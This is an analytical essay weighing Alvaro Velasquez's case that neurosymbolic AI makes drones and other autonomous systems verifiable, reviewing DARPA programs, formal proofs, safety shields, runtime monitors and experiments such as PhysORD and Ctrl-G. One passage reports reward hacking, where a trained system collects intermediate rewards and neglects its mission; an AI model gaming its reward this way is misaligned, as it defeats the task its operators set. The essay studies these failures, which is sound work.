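# Alvaro Velasquez's case for neurosymbolic AI as a route to verifiable autonomy

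## What Velasquez claims

Alvaro Velasquez, a computer scientist who managed research programs at the US defense research agency DARPA from 2022 to 2025, argues that neurosymbolic AI can make drones, vehicles and other autonomous systems easier to trust and verify, and cheaper to train, than systems that learn from data alone. Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, whose behavior depends on numerical weights learned from data, with symbolic reasoning, which is computation over explicit, meaningful structures such as rules, logic formulas, state machines, knowledge graphs or equations. Researchers also call these combinations hybrid systems.

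Much of Velasquez's argument depends on assurance, which means justified confidence, based on proofs, tests and other evidence, that a system will be safe and do its job. It must do both, because a drone that lands at the first sign of trouble may be safe but useless.

### Career and interests

Velasquez came to AI from formal methods, the part of computer science that uses mathematics to specify systems and prove things about them. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists a National Science Foundation fellowship in that field and a 2018 doctorate from the University of Central Florida. He then spent four years at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where he ran a machine intelligence portfolio of more than $30 million and held small grants for verifiable reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning is training by trial and error against a reward). His interest in proving things about learned behavior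 therefore predates his DARPA job.

Velasquez joined DARPA in August 2022 and became an assistant professor at the University of Colorado Boulder the same month. His most relevant DARPA programs here are Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), with a budget of $50 million, and Transfer from Imprecise and Abstract Models to Autonomous Technologies (TIAMAT), with $51 million. In the summary of its November 2022 podcast, *The model (and simulation) researcher* (2022), DARPA described him as "inheriting" ANSR and mentioned his idea for a next project on transferring neurosymbolic knowledge, to speed the use of machine learning in military simulation. TIAMAT appears to have grown out of that idea. It aims to transfer autonomy directly from low-fidelity simulations to the real world, according to *From Abstraction to Reality* (Noorani, Serlin and colleagues, 2025), which Velasquez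 co-wrote.

Velasquez has a professional and commercial stake in neurosymbolic AI. According to his CV, which runs into 2026, he left DARPA in August 2025, kept his post at CU Boulder and became chief executive of Neurosymbolic Intelligence. The company is building a foundation model for logistics (a foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that people adapt to many tasks). His CU Boulder staff page, *Alvaro Velasquez*, still lists him as a DARPA program manager, but the CV is more recent.

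### A drone with two parts

A drone that surveys a town might use a neural network to label objects in its camera images as people, trucks or power lines. Engineers supplied many labeled images, and an algorithm adjusted the network's weights until its labels were mostly right, without anyone writing down what a person looks like from above.

The flight rules work differently. Someone wrote them down, perhaps like this:

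> always (person detected → distance to person ≥ 30 meters)

A planner then searches only routes on which the formula holds. The formula is a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. Because the planner is a set of explicit steps, an engineer can attempt formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a model of the system meets the specification under stated assumptions.

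The proof covers the formula and the planner but not the perception network, so it assumes that "person detected" is true whenever there is a person. If the network misses someone lying in shadow, the drone can pass five meters overhead without violating the formula, because the formula's left-hand side never became true. Symbol grounding is the link between a symbol such as "person" and the things in the world it is meant to pick out. Distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use, makes that link less reliable, as when a network trained on summer images is used in snow. Engineers often add runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the system during operation and switches to a trusted fallback, such as climbing and hovering, when the system leaves safe limits.

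### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the case runs as follows.

1. Military systems meet unfamiliar conditions, and their designers have little data and computing power to prepare them.
2. Learned models are opaque and brittle, and engineers who find a defect can do little except retrain.
3. Engineers can analyze symbolic systems, but these cope badly with raw sensor data and with situations that the rule-writers did not foresee.
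4. A combination could therefore keep the strengths of both.

All of this is already in DARPA's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), the agency's call for research proposals. DARPA warned that retraining a model to repair a defect may not remove the defect or help the model generalize. It conceded that runtime monitors and fallbacks keep a system safe, but objected that a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that the mission fails. The case against pure learning is therefore partly about usefulness, not just safety.

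DARPA also acknowledged the limits of symbolic AI. Its example was Cyc, a decades-long project to write down common sense by hand, which had reached tens of millions of rules but was still inadequate for many real-world tasks.

Velasquez made the case with examples in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2022), the slides for a tutorial he gave at the AAAI conference in February 2023 (the title slide has the wrong year). To illustrate the shortage of data and computing power, he pointed to OpenAI Five, which beat world-class players at the video game Dota 2 after collecting 45,000 years' worth of play. Military simulators are too slow to supply that much data. Some of those on his slides take minutes per run, and one takes hours. Ten million one-minute runs, one after another, would take 19 years.

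Velasquez's example of unreliability was reward hacking. If a system earns a reward only when the whole mission succeeds, it gets almost no feedback, so engineers add smaller rewards along the way, and the system may learn to collect those and neglect the mission. A symbolic structure such as a state machine can help by spelling out the stages of the mission, and Velasquez had worked on rewards of that kind before he joined DARPA. For brittleness, he cited a 2019 experiment by Adam Gleave and colleagues in which one simulated humanoid had to stop another from getting past. The blocker won 86% of the time just by falling over, because its opponent had encountered nothing like this in training and its learned behavior broke down.

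The slides also show two car crashes from 2016, which support his case less than they seem to. In one, the camera of a Tesla on Autopilot failed to pick out a white truck against a bright sky. A logical rule about trucks would not have helped, because the system never identified a truck for the rule to apply to. In the other, a Google car pulled out on the assumption that a bus would yield. That is closer to a failure of reasoning than of perception, and a hand-written rule can contain a false assumption as easily as a neural network can. The crashes show that an autonomous car needs both good perception and good reasoning, but not that combining the two fixes either one.

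This is the weak point of the fourth step in general. Combining the two methods could keep their weaknesses as well as their strengths, with a network passing perception errors to an incomplete set of rules. DARPA's answer was that the integration must be deep. In the training procedure it sketched, the network first updates its weights from data in the usual way. A second process then searches for a combination of symbolic building blocks, such as equations or small programs, that can reproduce the same data. The result feeds back into the score that training optimizes, and the cycle repeats until the symbolic version stops changing. If that works, the symbols are tied to the data from the start rather than added afterwards. But DARPA called the procedure "notional" and left applicants free to propose others, so it is better read as a research direction than as a known method.

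### Whose words are whose

It would be wrong to credit Velasquez with the whole call for proposals, which is dated June 1, 2022, two months before he arrived. A press release issued two days after the call named Sandeep Neema as ANSR's program manager (DARPA, 2022). The call has no byline, but Neema is more likely than Velasquez to have written it.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) quotes Velasquez as saying that trust is, informally, "confidence in an autonomous system's ability to perform an underspecified task". That wording, too, is in the 2022 call, as is most of the sentence after it. The 2023 quotation adds his belief that integrating neural learning with symbolic reasoning is "the key to achieving this trust".

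The call for proposals also has a definition of a trustworthy system, which is more demanding than the informal definition of trust. Such a system must be:

- robust to disturbances, both those that knowledge of the domain would suggest and those that an adversary would devise;
- supported by an assurance framework, which creates and analyzes varied kinds of evidence about safety and risk;
- predictable with respect to "some specification" and to models of fitness, meaning fitness for the task.

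By these definitions, trust concerns an *underspecified* task, one that nobody has fully written down, while predictability is relative to a specification. The two are compatible, since "survey the town" can stay vague while "stay 30 meters from people" is exact. But because any proof is also relative to a specification, proofs can supply only part of what DARPA meant by trust, and the rest has to come from testing and experience.

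Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) reused several sentences of the agency's call almost word for word in *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws*, with Neema now among the co-authors. They also softened the 2022 claim that models with no knowledge of underlying mechanisms "are unable to generalize" beyond their training data, writing instead that such models "struggle to".

### How strong the claim is

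Velasquez's own statements are mostly much milder than the claim that pure deep learning cannot be assured. He concluded in his tutorial that integrating neural and symbolic methods "has the potential to" improve efficiency, robustness and trust. The abstract of a 2022 talk, Stony Brook University's *Challenges and Opportunities in Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, describes deep learning as "tremendously successful" but with shortcomings in data, robustness and trust. He also acknowledges difficulties with neurosymbolic AI, including two in the abstract in Duke University's *ECE Seminar Alvaro Velasquez* (2025): how symbolic and neural systems should correspond to each other, and the scale of modern models.

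Velasquez claims less in his 2025 article than the title of his 2024 talks, "Refuting the Bitter Lesson", suggests. The bitter lesson is Richard Sutton's thesis that general methods which exploit more computation have always, in the long run, beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In the article, Velasquez and his colleagues offered AlphaStar, a StarCraft program that did far worse without its store of human games, as a counterexample, but granted that it "does not invalidate the bitter lesson" because longer training might have closed the gap. They called scaling and symbolic knowledge "complementary" and warned against relying too heavily on either. They were firmest about reasoning, concluding that current models learn statistical patterns and that scale alone "may not suffice". That part of the article should carry little weight today, because the evidence they cited comes from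 tests of models up to OpenAI's o1, from 2024, which are now several generations old.

His wording is sometimes stronger, as with "the key" rather than "has the potential to". In a June 2025 interview, CU Boulder's *To 'democratize' AI, make it work more like a human brain*, he said that a model trained on existing molecules is "not going to produce" a truly novel one, because it lies too far outside the training data. That claim is about drug discovery and doesn't bear on whether anyone can assure a drone. The nearest thing to an impossibility claim about assurance is in DARPA's 2022 call, which he didn't write. There the agency described learned models' weakness to adversarial inputs as fundamental, according to theory, but that is only one kind of failure.

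The fair reading of Velasquez's claim is that, for systems short of data and computing power, adding symbolic structure should produce more trust with fewer resources than scaling alone would. A single well-assured neural network would refute the claim that pure deep learning cannot be assured, but it would be only weak evidence against this comparative claim, which has to be tested by comparing the two approaches directly.

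Even the comparative version combines several benefits. One slide in the tutorial lists reliability, safety, efficiency, robustness, generalization and trust, and defines trust as "transparency, verifiability, or explainability". The "or" obscures the differences between those three properties. It helps to separate out three claims, because each needs different evidence.

One of Velasquez's claims is that people can verify hybrid systems. Verification takes a proof, and a proof covers only what its specification covers. *Foundation Models for Logistics* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025), which Velasquez co-wrote, sets a modest target. Its guarantees cover whether the software has interpreted the user's goal correctly, so a plan that serves that goal could still be bad or dangerous.

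Velasquez also claims that people can understand neurosymbolic hybrids, which only experiments with human readers can settle. Verifying a system doesn't guarantee that people can understand it, since a computer can check a state machine with a million states that no one could follow. Being easy to read doesn't make a rule correct either, and a short rule that anyone can read may be false.

The last claim, and the focus of most of the 2025 article, is that hybrids need less data and computing power. Velasquez and colleagues say little there about guarantees. They discuss formal verification as a training signal. Software checks how many of the required properties each of a model's outputs satisfies, ranks the outputs, and uses the ranking to fine-tune the model. This makes compliant outputs more likely but doesn't prove that any particular output will comply. Building the laws of physics into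 a network's training can also help it learn quickly, but the network may still be as opaque as any other.

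## What formal proofs can guarantee

The claim that people can verify hybrid systems is the easiest of the three to state exactly, because formal verification follows a fixed procedure. An engineer writes a specification, builds a mathematical model of the system and its surroundings, and proves that every behavior the model allows complies with the specification. Testing, by contrast, covers only the runs that someone tried. But the proof applies to the real system only if the system and its surroundings behave as the model does.

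### A proof about recharging

Velasquez worked out a clear example of a formal guarantee at the Air Force Research Laboratory, in *Steady-State Policy Synthesis for Verifiable Control* (2019). He wanted controllers that provably spend a required share of their time in particular states.

His model is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. A controller, or policy, chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s). Once the policy is fixed, the probability of moving from s to s′ is

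> P(s′ | s) = Σₐ T(s′ | s, a) π(a | s)

Write p(s) for the long-run share of steps that the system spends in state s. These shares satisfy the steady-state equations:

> Σₛ p(s) P(s′ | s) = p(s′) for every state s′, and Σₛ p(s) = 1

The share of steps that end in a state equals the share of steps spent there. The specification sets a minimum and a maximum for the total share of steps spent in some group of states.

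For example, a drone might have two states, Patrol and Recharge. At each step, it moves from Patrol to Recharge with probability q, which the controller sets, and back with probability 0.5. In the long run, moves in the two directions must balance, so if r is the share of steps spent in Recharge, then (1 − r)q = 0.5r, and r = q/(q + 0.5). Spending at least 25% of steps in Recharge therefore requires q ≥ 1/6.

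Suppose the true return probability is 0.8. With q = 1/6, the drone spends only about 17% of its steps in Recharge. The proof is still valid, but it relied on a model with the wrong return probability.

Engineers can protect themselves by proving the result for a range of models. If they know only that the return probability lies between 0.5 and 0.8, they can set q to 4/15, or about 0.27, which guarantees that the drone spends at least 25% of its time recharging anywhere in that range. If the true probability is 0.5, though, the drone will spend 35% of its time recharging. The guarantee would still fail if the true probability were outside the range, for example at 0.9.

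Simple algebra is enough for two states but not for thousands, because the shares and the policy are both unknown and the equations multiply them together. Velasquez replaced each product with a single unknown, x(s, a) = p(s) π(a | s), which is the share of all steps on which the system is in state s and takes action a. This turns the search into a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently:

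> maximize Σ x(s, a) R(s, a)
>
> subject to Σ x(s, a) T(s′ | s, a) = Σₐ x(s′, a) for every s′, Σ x(s, a) = 1, and the limits in the specification

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Dividing x(s, a) by the total share for state s recovers the policy. In the example, the drone is in Patrol on 75% of steps and leaves for Recharge on 12.5% of steps, so when it is in Patrol, it leaves for Recharge with probability 12.5/75, or 1/6.

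Velasquez added constraints to ensure that the system can get from every state to every other, since the equations can otherwise have false solutions. Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues (2021), in *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications*, gave an example of a system that moves to one of two dead ends, with probabilities of 60% and 40%, and stays there. Any split between the dead ends satisfies the equations, even 100 to 0. The 2019 method cannot handle such models, but Atia and Velasquez (2020), in *Steady-State Planning in Expected Reward Multichain MDPs*, extended the approach to them.

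In the 2019 paper's example, a robot moving among 16 locations must spend at least 70% of its time at communication links and between 1% and 10% at a rendezvous point, and must avoid radioactive areas. Under the computed policy, it spends 71% of its time at the links, 1.8% at the rendezvous point and none in radioactive areas. Velasquez also timed the method on random models. The faster of two solvers took under a second for 1,000 states and about nine minutes for 10,000. Ten thousand states is small for a drone, since a 100-by-100 grid has that many cells before adding altitude, battery level or moving people. None of these tests included a neural network, so they are good evidence that engineers can verify symbolic planners, but not that they can verify a hybrid, which also has a learned part.

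### Keeping a network inside a proof

DARPA's 2022 call cited *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) as a reason for confidence in hybrids. The paper's system, Revel, has two controllers, a neural network and a symbolic "shield". The shield divides the possible states into regions and applies a simple linear formula in each.

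A verifier proves the shield safe by finding a set of states, known as an invariant, that includes every starting state and no unsafe state. The shield must never leave this set, even if the environment behaves as badly as the model permits. Revel then applies one rule at every step:

> if every state that the network's action could lead to is in the invariant, take that action; otherwise, take the shield's action

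Either way the system stays inside the invariant, so nobody needs to verify the network. This mattered because the best tools of the time could not verify any of the networks in these tests within half an hour. During training, Revel alternates between improving the network and building a new shield that imitates the network as closely as it can while remaining provably safe.

Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten simulated control tasks, such as following another car and steering around an obstacle. They compared it with DDPG, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and CPO, an algorithm designed for safer learning. Both broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks. On the pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run and DDPG 92; on a racing task, CPO averaged 22 and DDPG 4,956. Revel's proof rules out such violations as long as the worst-case model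 is right. Safety reduced performance only a little, since Revel matched or beat DDPG on seven tasks. But building shields took a lot of computation, averaging 87% of Revel's training time when two tasks with very simple safety rules are left out. On the slowest task, building shields took nearly eight hours, while training the network took 72 minutes.

The guarantee holds for a limited number of steps and relies on a worst-case model that the researchers built by hand for each task. The controllers also received quantities such as position and speed directly, so perception was not part of the problem. DARPA wrote that the approach stays safe "in an unknown environment", but Anderson and colleagues trained and measured each controller in the same environment and listed the fixed worst-case model as a limitation. Their result is narrower than DARPA's description, because it shows only that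 a learned controller can be proven safe if someone can specify the worst-case behavior of its environment.

### Turning a network into a state machine

Another approach is to train the network first and then extract something provable from it. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) did this for recurrent networks in *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Recurrent networks carry a memory from one step to the next, which suits them to tasks where the system sees only part of its surroundings. But that memory consists of continuous numbers, so it has no finite list of states to check.

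The researchers inserted a small extra network that compresses the memory into a few values, each −1, 0 or 1. Three such values allow at most 27 distinct memories. They ran the modified network in simulation, recorded which memory followed which after each action and observation, and built a state machine from the record. The state machine and a model of the environment together form a system with fixed probabilities of moving between states, the kind Velasquez analyzed. Standard software can then compute the probability that the system meets a specification.

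If the machine fails, the software identifies the states responsible. The researchers then train the network on more data if the machine's choices in those states are close to random, or give the machine more memory if its choices are definite. In one example, a controller must reach a goal with at least 90% probability from three positions that look identical. A machine with one memory state that always goes up succeeds a third of the time, while a machine with two can alternate between up and down and meets the requirement. The method worked on models with up to millions of states, about a thousand times more than comparable methods could handle.

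But the proof covers only the machine, and Carr and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. The machine comes from sample runs, so the two may differ in a situation that those runs never reached, and the network could fly into restricted airspace there. The simplest remedy is to discard the network and let the machine fly the drone, though any skill that the compression removed would be lost. Otherwise someone has to prove that the two behave alike, which brings back the problem of verifying a network.

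### When the symbols or the rules are wrong

All these proofs assume that the symbols are correct. Suppose a drone must never cross a no-fly marker, and its detector misses a marker in 1% of looks. However sound the rule is, if the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 100 looks is about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

A single miss does not always cause a violation. If the drone takes three independent looks before it crosses any line, it will miss a marker on all three only once in a million. But real misses are often not independent. When snow covers the marker, all three looks fail together, and if the network has learned incorrectly what a marker looks like, extra looks may never help. The drone's safety therefore depends on facts about cameras, markers and weather, which engineers have to establish by testing.

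I think this is the most serious objection to the claim that symbolic structure makes autonomy verifiable, and even supporters of hybrid systems accept its premise.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) advocate neurosymbolic designs but concede that the link between observations and symbols is often incomplete in open-world settings, and that perception alone cannot remove the uncertainty. They want perception systems to attach evidence and an uncertainty estimate to each label, and to report "unknown" when conditions violate the designers' assumptions.

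Specifications can also be incomplete. The 25% minimum for recharging is an average, so it doesn't limit how long the drone can go between recharges. With q = 1/6, a drone in Patrol has a 2.6% chance of staying there for the next 20 steps. If its battery lasts fewer than 20 steps, it can satisfy the specification and still crash. Anderson and colleagues warned that this sort of gap could give inexpert users of their method a false sense of security.

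One reply is that engineers at least know what to monitor when a guarantee's assumptions are stated. This works well for the recharging example. If the true return probability is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the drone will leave Recharge about 40 times in 50 steps there instead of the expected 25. That gap is more than four standard deviations, so simply counting departures would expose the mistake.

The reply is weaker for the no-fly marker, because a drone cannot count the markers it failed to detect. Checking that assumption requires an independent source, such as a map, a different sensor or a person who reviews the footage. A requirement that nobody wrote down will also have no monitor. DARPA's call allowed for gaps like these by asking researchers to map the "assured region" of a system's behavior and to estimate the risk in "regions of no-assurance".

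### Verifying the network directly

An alternative is to prove properties of the network itself, which Velasquez has also worked on. He co-wrote *The Octatope Abstract Domain for Verification of Neural Networks* and its extended version, *The hexatope and octatope abstract domains for neural network verification* (2024), with Bak, Dohmen and colleagues.

In the networks studied, each neuron computes a weighted sum and replaces a negative result with zero. To verify a network, software starts with the set of all permitted inputs and works out the set of possible outputs layer by layer. Whenever a neuron's sum could be either positive or negative, the software must split the set and follow both parts. Checking whether a split is needed usually means solving a linear program, and a single analysis can involve tens of thousands of these. The software can rule out many splits without a linear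 program by enclosing the set in an octatope, a many-sided shape that fits it fairly tightly.

Bak and colleagues tested the idea on ACAS Xu, a family of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. For one network, octatopes reduced the number of linear programs in this step from 91,762 to 2,571; a perfect filter would have left 1,886. But keeping the octatopes tight required another 115,200 linear programs, so the total was higher than with no filter. An older, cruder shape used only 11,152 in total. The researchers acknowledged that they had no overall speed-up yet and called for better algorithms and solvers.

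Formal verification is limited both by speed and by the difficulty of specifying what a network should do. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, so an engineer can specify what it should do when that aircraft is straight ahead. A camera network's inputs are pixels, and nobody knows how to write a formula that picks out every image of a pedestrian. Engineers can instead try to prove that small changes to a particular image won't change the label the network gives it, but that label may already be wrong.

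Both problems remain in 2026. Zheng and colleagues write that direct verification of large foundation models faces "severe scalability and specification challenges". *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists recurrent networks and teams of learning agents as open challenges. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes exact worst-case verification of recurrent networks as computationally prohibitive. Its method instead estimates the probability of a violation over histories that are likely to occur, which provides useful evidence but not a worst-case guarantee.

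Direct verification works for some small networks with meaningful inputs, so a system can be verifiable without a symbolic part. It does not work for the perception networks that most need it, but hybrid systems have no proofs for those networks either.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance leaves the network unverified. Engineers need proofs only for the monitor, the trusted fallback and the switch between them, so the size of the network matters much less. Zheng and colleagues make this arrangement the bottom layer of their proposed design, but they present a research agenda, not results in the field.

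The force of DARPA's objection that frequent fallbacks defeat the mission depends on how often they occur. If a monitor has a 1% chance of triggering at each of 100 independent checks, it will interrupt 63% of missions. The experiments with Revel give some idea of how much the quality of the fallback matters, because one of the comparison systems had a fixed shield. Revel outperformed it on four of the ten tasks, and by a wide margin on two. So a crude fallback can hurt performance, but on most of these tasks the researchers reported no advantage from replacing it.

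Revel is a kind of runtime assurance, with a fallback that improves during training. *A Survey on Verification and Validation, Testing and Evaluations* (Renkhoff, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which Velasquez co-wrote, treats safety shields as neurosymbolic AI. The choice is often between adding a simple symbolic safeguard to a network and integrating the two more deeply. DARPA wanted deep integration, but the survey found that current testing and verification methods do not apply by default to some neurosymbolic designs. Revel's proof depends on a clear boundary between the network and the shield, and a design that blurs it may be harder to verify.

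Runtime assurance doesn't solve the grounding problem. If the monitor relies on the same camera network as the controller, it will not react to a marker that the network missed.

### Proofs written by AI

Proofs about ordinary software have traditionally taken years of expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. Language models can now write some machine-checkable proofs about code, which should reduce the work required.

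These proofs do not show what a learned perception system will do, because its behavior depends mainly on its weights. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers. Even if a proof shows that it does so correctly and never crashes, the network may still label a pedestrian as a shadow. Nobody has an exact statement of "recognizes pedestrians" to prove, as programmers do for "no memory errors".

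Easier proofs should help with planners, monitors and fallbacks, which are ordinary code with requirements that people can write down. That makes hybrids more attractive than a network on its own, but it equally strengthens the case for a plain network with a verified fallback.

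## What experiments show about data, generalization and interpretability

Experiments are needed to test whether hybrids learn from less data and whether people can understand them, because proofs cannot settle either question. The claim about data also needs an explanation, and Velasquez and colleagues offered one in 2025.

### The proposed training loop

Researchers often picture training as a walk downhill. Each position in the landscape is one setting of the network's weights, and the height is the network's error on the training data. The algorithm repeatedly steps in the direction that reduces the error fastest. This works well where the landscape is smooth. In sharp regions, where a small change in the weights changes the error abruptly, training is more likely to end in a poor solution. Velasquez and colleagues think that current models overcome sharpness with sheer quantities of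 data and parameters, and they propose a cheaper way around it:

1. Train a network on data in the usual way until it reaches a sharp region.
2. Translate ("lift") what it has learned into symbols, such as a state machine or equations.
3. Reason over the symbols to get past the sharp region.
4. Translate ("project") the result back into weights in a smooth region, and resume training.

Small networks would then be enough for the smooth stretches.

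The loop develops the cycle that DARPA sketched in 2022, and it is still a proposal. The article describes what such models "would" do and reports no experiment on the whole loop. The hard part is the translation. Let E(w) be the error of a network with weights w, and let L, R and P stand for lifting, reasoning and projecting. One pass reduces the error only if

> E(P(R(L(w)))) < E(w)

Even perfect reasoning can fail this test, because either translation may lose more than the reasoning gains.

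Researchers have tested the two translations separately. The article cites work that translates networks into symbols, such as Carr and colleagues' extraction of state machines. For translating symbols into networks, it cites a physics model that learned from a single video how objects deform. The article's most striking examples, PhysORD and Ctrl-G, don't run the loop. People supply the equations in PhysORD, and the symbolic part of Ctrl-G steers a network's output without changing its weights.

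### Predicting an off-road vehicle

*PhysORD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) predicts where an all-terrain vehicle will be in two seconds, given its current motion and the driver's throttle, steering and brake inputs. Two small neural networks estimate the forces on the vehicle and the changes in its potential energy, which are hard to measure. The model then uses standard equations of mechanics to compute the next position. The baseline was the best purely neural model published with TartanDrive, a dataset of real off-road drives.

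PhysORD's error, a score that combines position and orientation, was 0.73, 47% lower than the baseline's 1.37. It had 5,800 parameters to the baseline's 188,800 and reached the baseline's best score in 0.17% of the training time. With 1% of the training data, taken from five drives, its error rose to 1.43, while the baseline's rose almost sixfold.

These are strong results, but the 2025 article overstates them when it says that such networks "outperform models one hundred times their size while using 1% of the data". The baseline was about 33 times larger than PhysORD, and PhysORD with 1% of the data did slightly worse than the baseline with all of it. Elsewhere the article says only that PhysORD matched the baseline, which is more accurate.

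The 47% figure comes from a score that penalizes large errors heavily, and the neural baseline occasionally predicted wildly unrealistic paths. The average distance between predicted and actual positions fell by 24%, and the average orientation error by only 2%. Most of the gain came on loose ground such as mud and dirt, and the baseline scored slightly better on cement.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a second hybrid, which combined a network with a cruder physical model that assumes constant velocity. Its average position error was 21% larger than that of the purely neural baseline, and its orientation error was more than three times as large. So the benefit depended on good physics, not just on adding symbolic structure.

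None of this proves that a vehicle is safe. A safety specification has to rule out harmful motions that conservation laws allow, such as rolling into a ravine. A proof would also need a limit on the prediction error in every permitted state, like the one the worst-case models behind Revel's shields provide. PhysORD, by contrast, computes forces with unverified networks, and its reported errors are averages.

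### Making a language model follow rules

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it can easily write itself into a corner where it can no longer meet a requirement naturally. Ctrl-G, which Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024) presented in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* with funding from DARPA's ANSR program, looks ahead. The researchers first trained a hidden Markov model, a simpler statistical model with a finite set of hidden states, to imitate the language model. They wrote each requirement as a state machine that accepts or rejects a text. Because both have finitely many states, software can compute how likely the simpler model is to meet the requirement from any point. Ctrl-G then picks the next token with probability proportional to

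> p(token | text so far) × q(requirement met | text so far, token)

where p comes from the language model and q from its imitation. A token that would make the requirement impossible gets a q of zero, so the finished text always complies.

The main test used 800 story passages. Each model had to continue a story or fill a gap in it, usually with required phrases, a word limit or both. People rated the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing the requirements, and a text counted as satisfactory if it met them and scored above 3. A 7-billion-parameter model with Ctrl-G produced satisfactory continuations 92% of the time, against 56% for GPT-4, and satisfactory insertions 79% of the time, against 24%. Raters scored GPT-4's continuations higher (4.40 against 4.08), but GPT-4 often failed to meet the requirements.

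The comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, which received the requirements only as instructions. The researchers sampled 128 answers per question from each model, and for GPT-4 they kept the most probable one whether or not it complied. A short program that first discarded the non-compliant answers would probably have closed much of the gap. GPT-4 combined with such a program would also be a hybrid, so the experiment supports symbolic checks in general more strongly than Ctrl-G's particular method.

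Ctrl-G's guarantee also covers only the form of a text, so a math solution can contain every number in the question and still be wrong. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues used Ctrl-G to encourage the base model to mention all the numbers in 293 school math problems where it had ignored some of them. Accuracy rose by 3.4 points, to 28.3%.

Both studies show that hybrids could beat larger models of their time on narrow tasks, but the studies are now dated, and newer comparisons are needed to determine whether the advantage lasted.

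### The bitter lesson

Velasquez and colleagues accept much of the evidence for Sutton's bitter lesson, the idea that computation eventually beats built-in human knowledge. In computer vision, learned features replaced those designed by engineers. In Go, AlphaGo Zero beat programs that relied on human tactics. They add that a bias toward human tactics might have prevented the discovery of "move 37", a famously surprising move. But an earlier version of AlphaGo played that move in 2016, after first learning from human games, so the example supports their own position that human knowledge and discovery can coexist.

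Its main counterexample, AlphaStar, is weaker than it looks because it shows the value of human examples, not of rules or logic. AlphaStar depended on human games as data. A neural network learned by imitation from 987,000 replays by the top 22% of StarCraft players, much as a language model learns from human text.

The article also replies, more convincingly, that some systems, such as small drones, cannot scale. Sutton's thesis is about the long run, so it can be true even if a hybrid is the best system to put on a drone now. PhysORD directly supports this reply.

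### Reasoning in 2026

The article's most ambitious doubt is whether scaling alone can produce rigorous reasoning. ARC-AGI-3 is a good test of this because it consists of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to work out. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, leading models scored under 1%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Brian Buntz reported in *R&D World* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup by September. With OpenAI's adapter, it scored 99.9% and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

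So the doubt has aged badly, since these models now work out the rules of games they have not seen.

It is less clear whether this counts as "scaling alone". OpenAI's adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, which improves its memory without adding knowledge of the games. Strands Agents, which develops software for AI agents, reported that its toolkit raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, observed that Astra invents a compact algebraic notation for the games and builds its own tools.

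Symbols evidently help. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) reject the idea that scaling is enough. They count even a language model with a code interpreter as neurosymbolic, though they note that this is debatable. But Astra devised its own notation, which is much closer to Sutton's advice to build systems that can discover things than to a design in which engineers supply the symbols.

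However, the ability to reason does not assure that a system is reliable. A system that fails 1% of the time would still complete 300 independent trials without a failure about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so even a perfect score on 300 trials would not rule out a failure rate that is unacceptable in an aircraft. The games also differ from any mission a drone would fly. Since GPT-6.2 Astra's score depends so heavily on the setup, engineers would have to assure the whole system, including its memory and tools.

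### Whether hybrids need their own training

With strong general models, developers may be able to keep the symbolic program without training special networks for it. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*. They compared hybrids that train a network together with a symbolic program to hybrids that prompt an existing foundation model to extract the symbols and then pass them to a program.

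| Dataset | Task | More accurate hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum5 | Add five handwritten digits | Trained, by 11 points |
| HWF5 | Evaluate a handwritten formula | Trained, by 25 points |
| CLUTRR | Infer a family relationship from a story | Prompted, by 39 points |
| Leaf | Identify a plant from a photo of a leaf | Trained, by 31 points |
| CLEVR | Answer questions about a picture of simple objects | Prompted, by 15 points |

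The trained hybrids outperformed the prompted ones on three of the five tasks, so the case for prompting depends on other evidence. The gap narrowed as the foundation models got larger, and the best ones in the study, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are far behind today's. Prompted hybrids were also less affected by distribution shift. On handwritten formulas, adding a little noise to the images lowered the trained hybrid's score by 21 points and the prompted hybrid's by 6. On leaves, the scores fell by 11 and 6 points, respectively.

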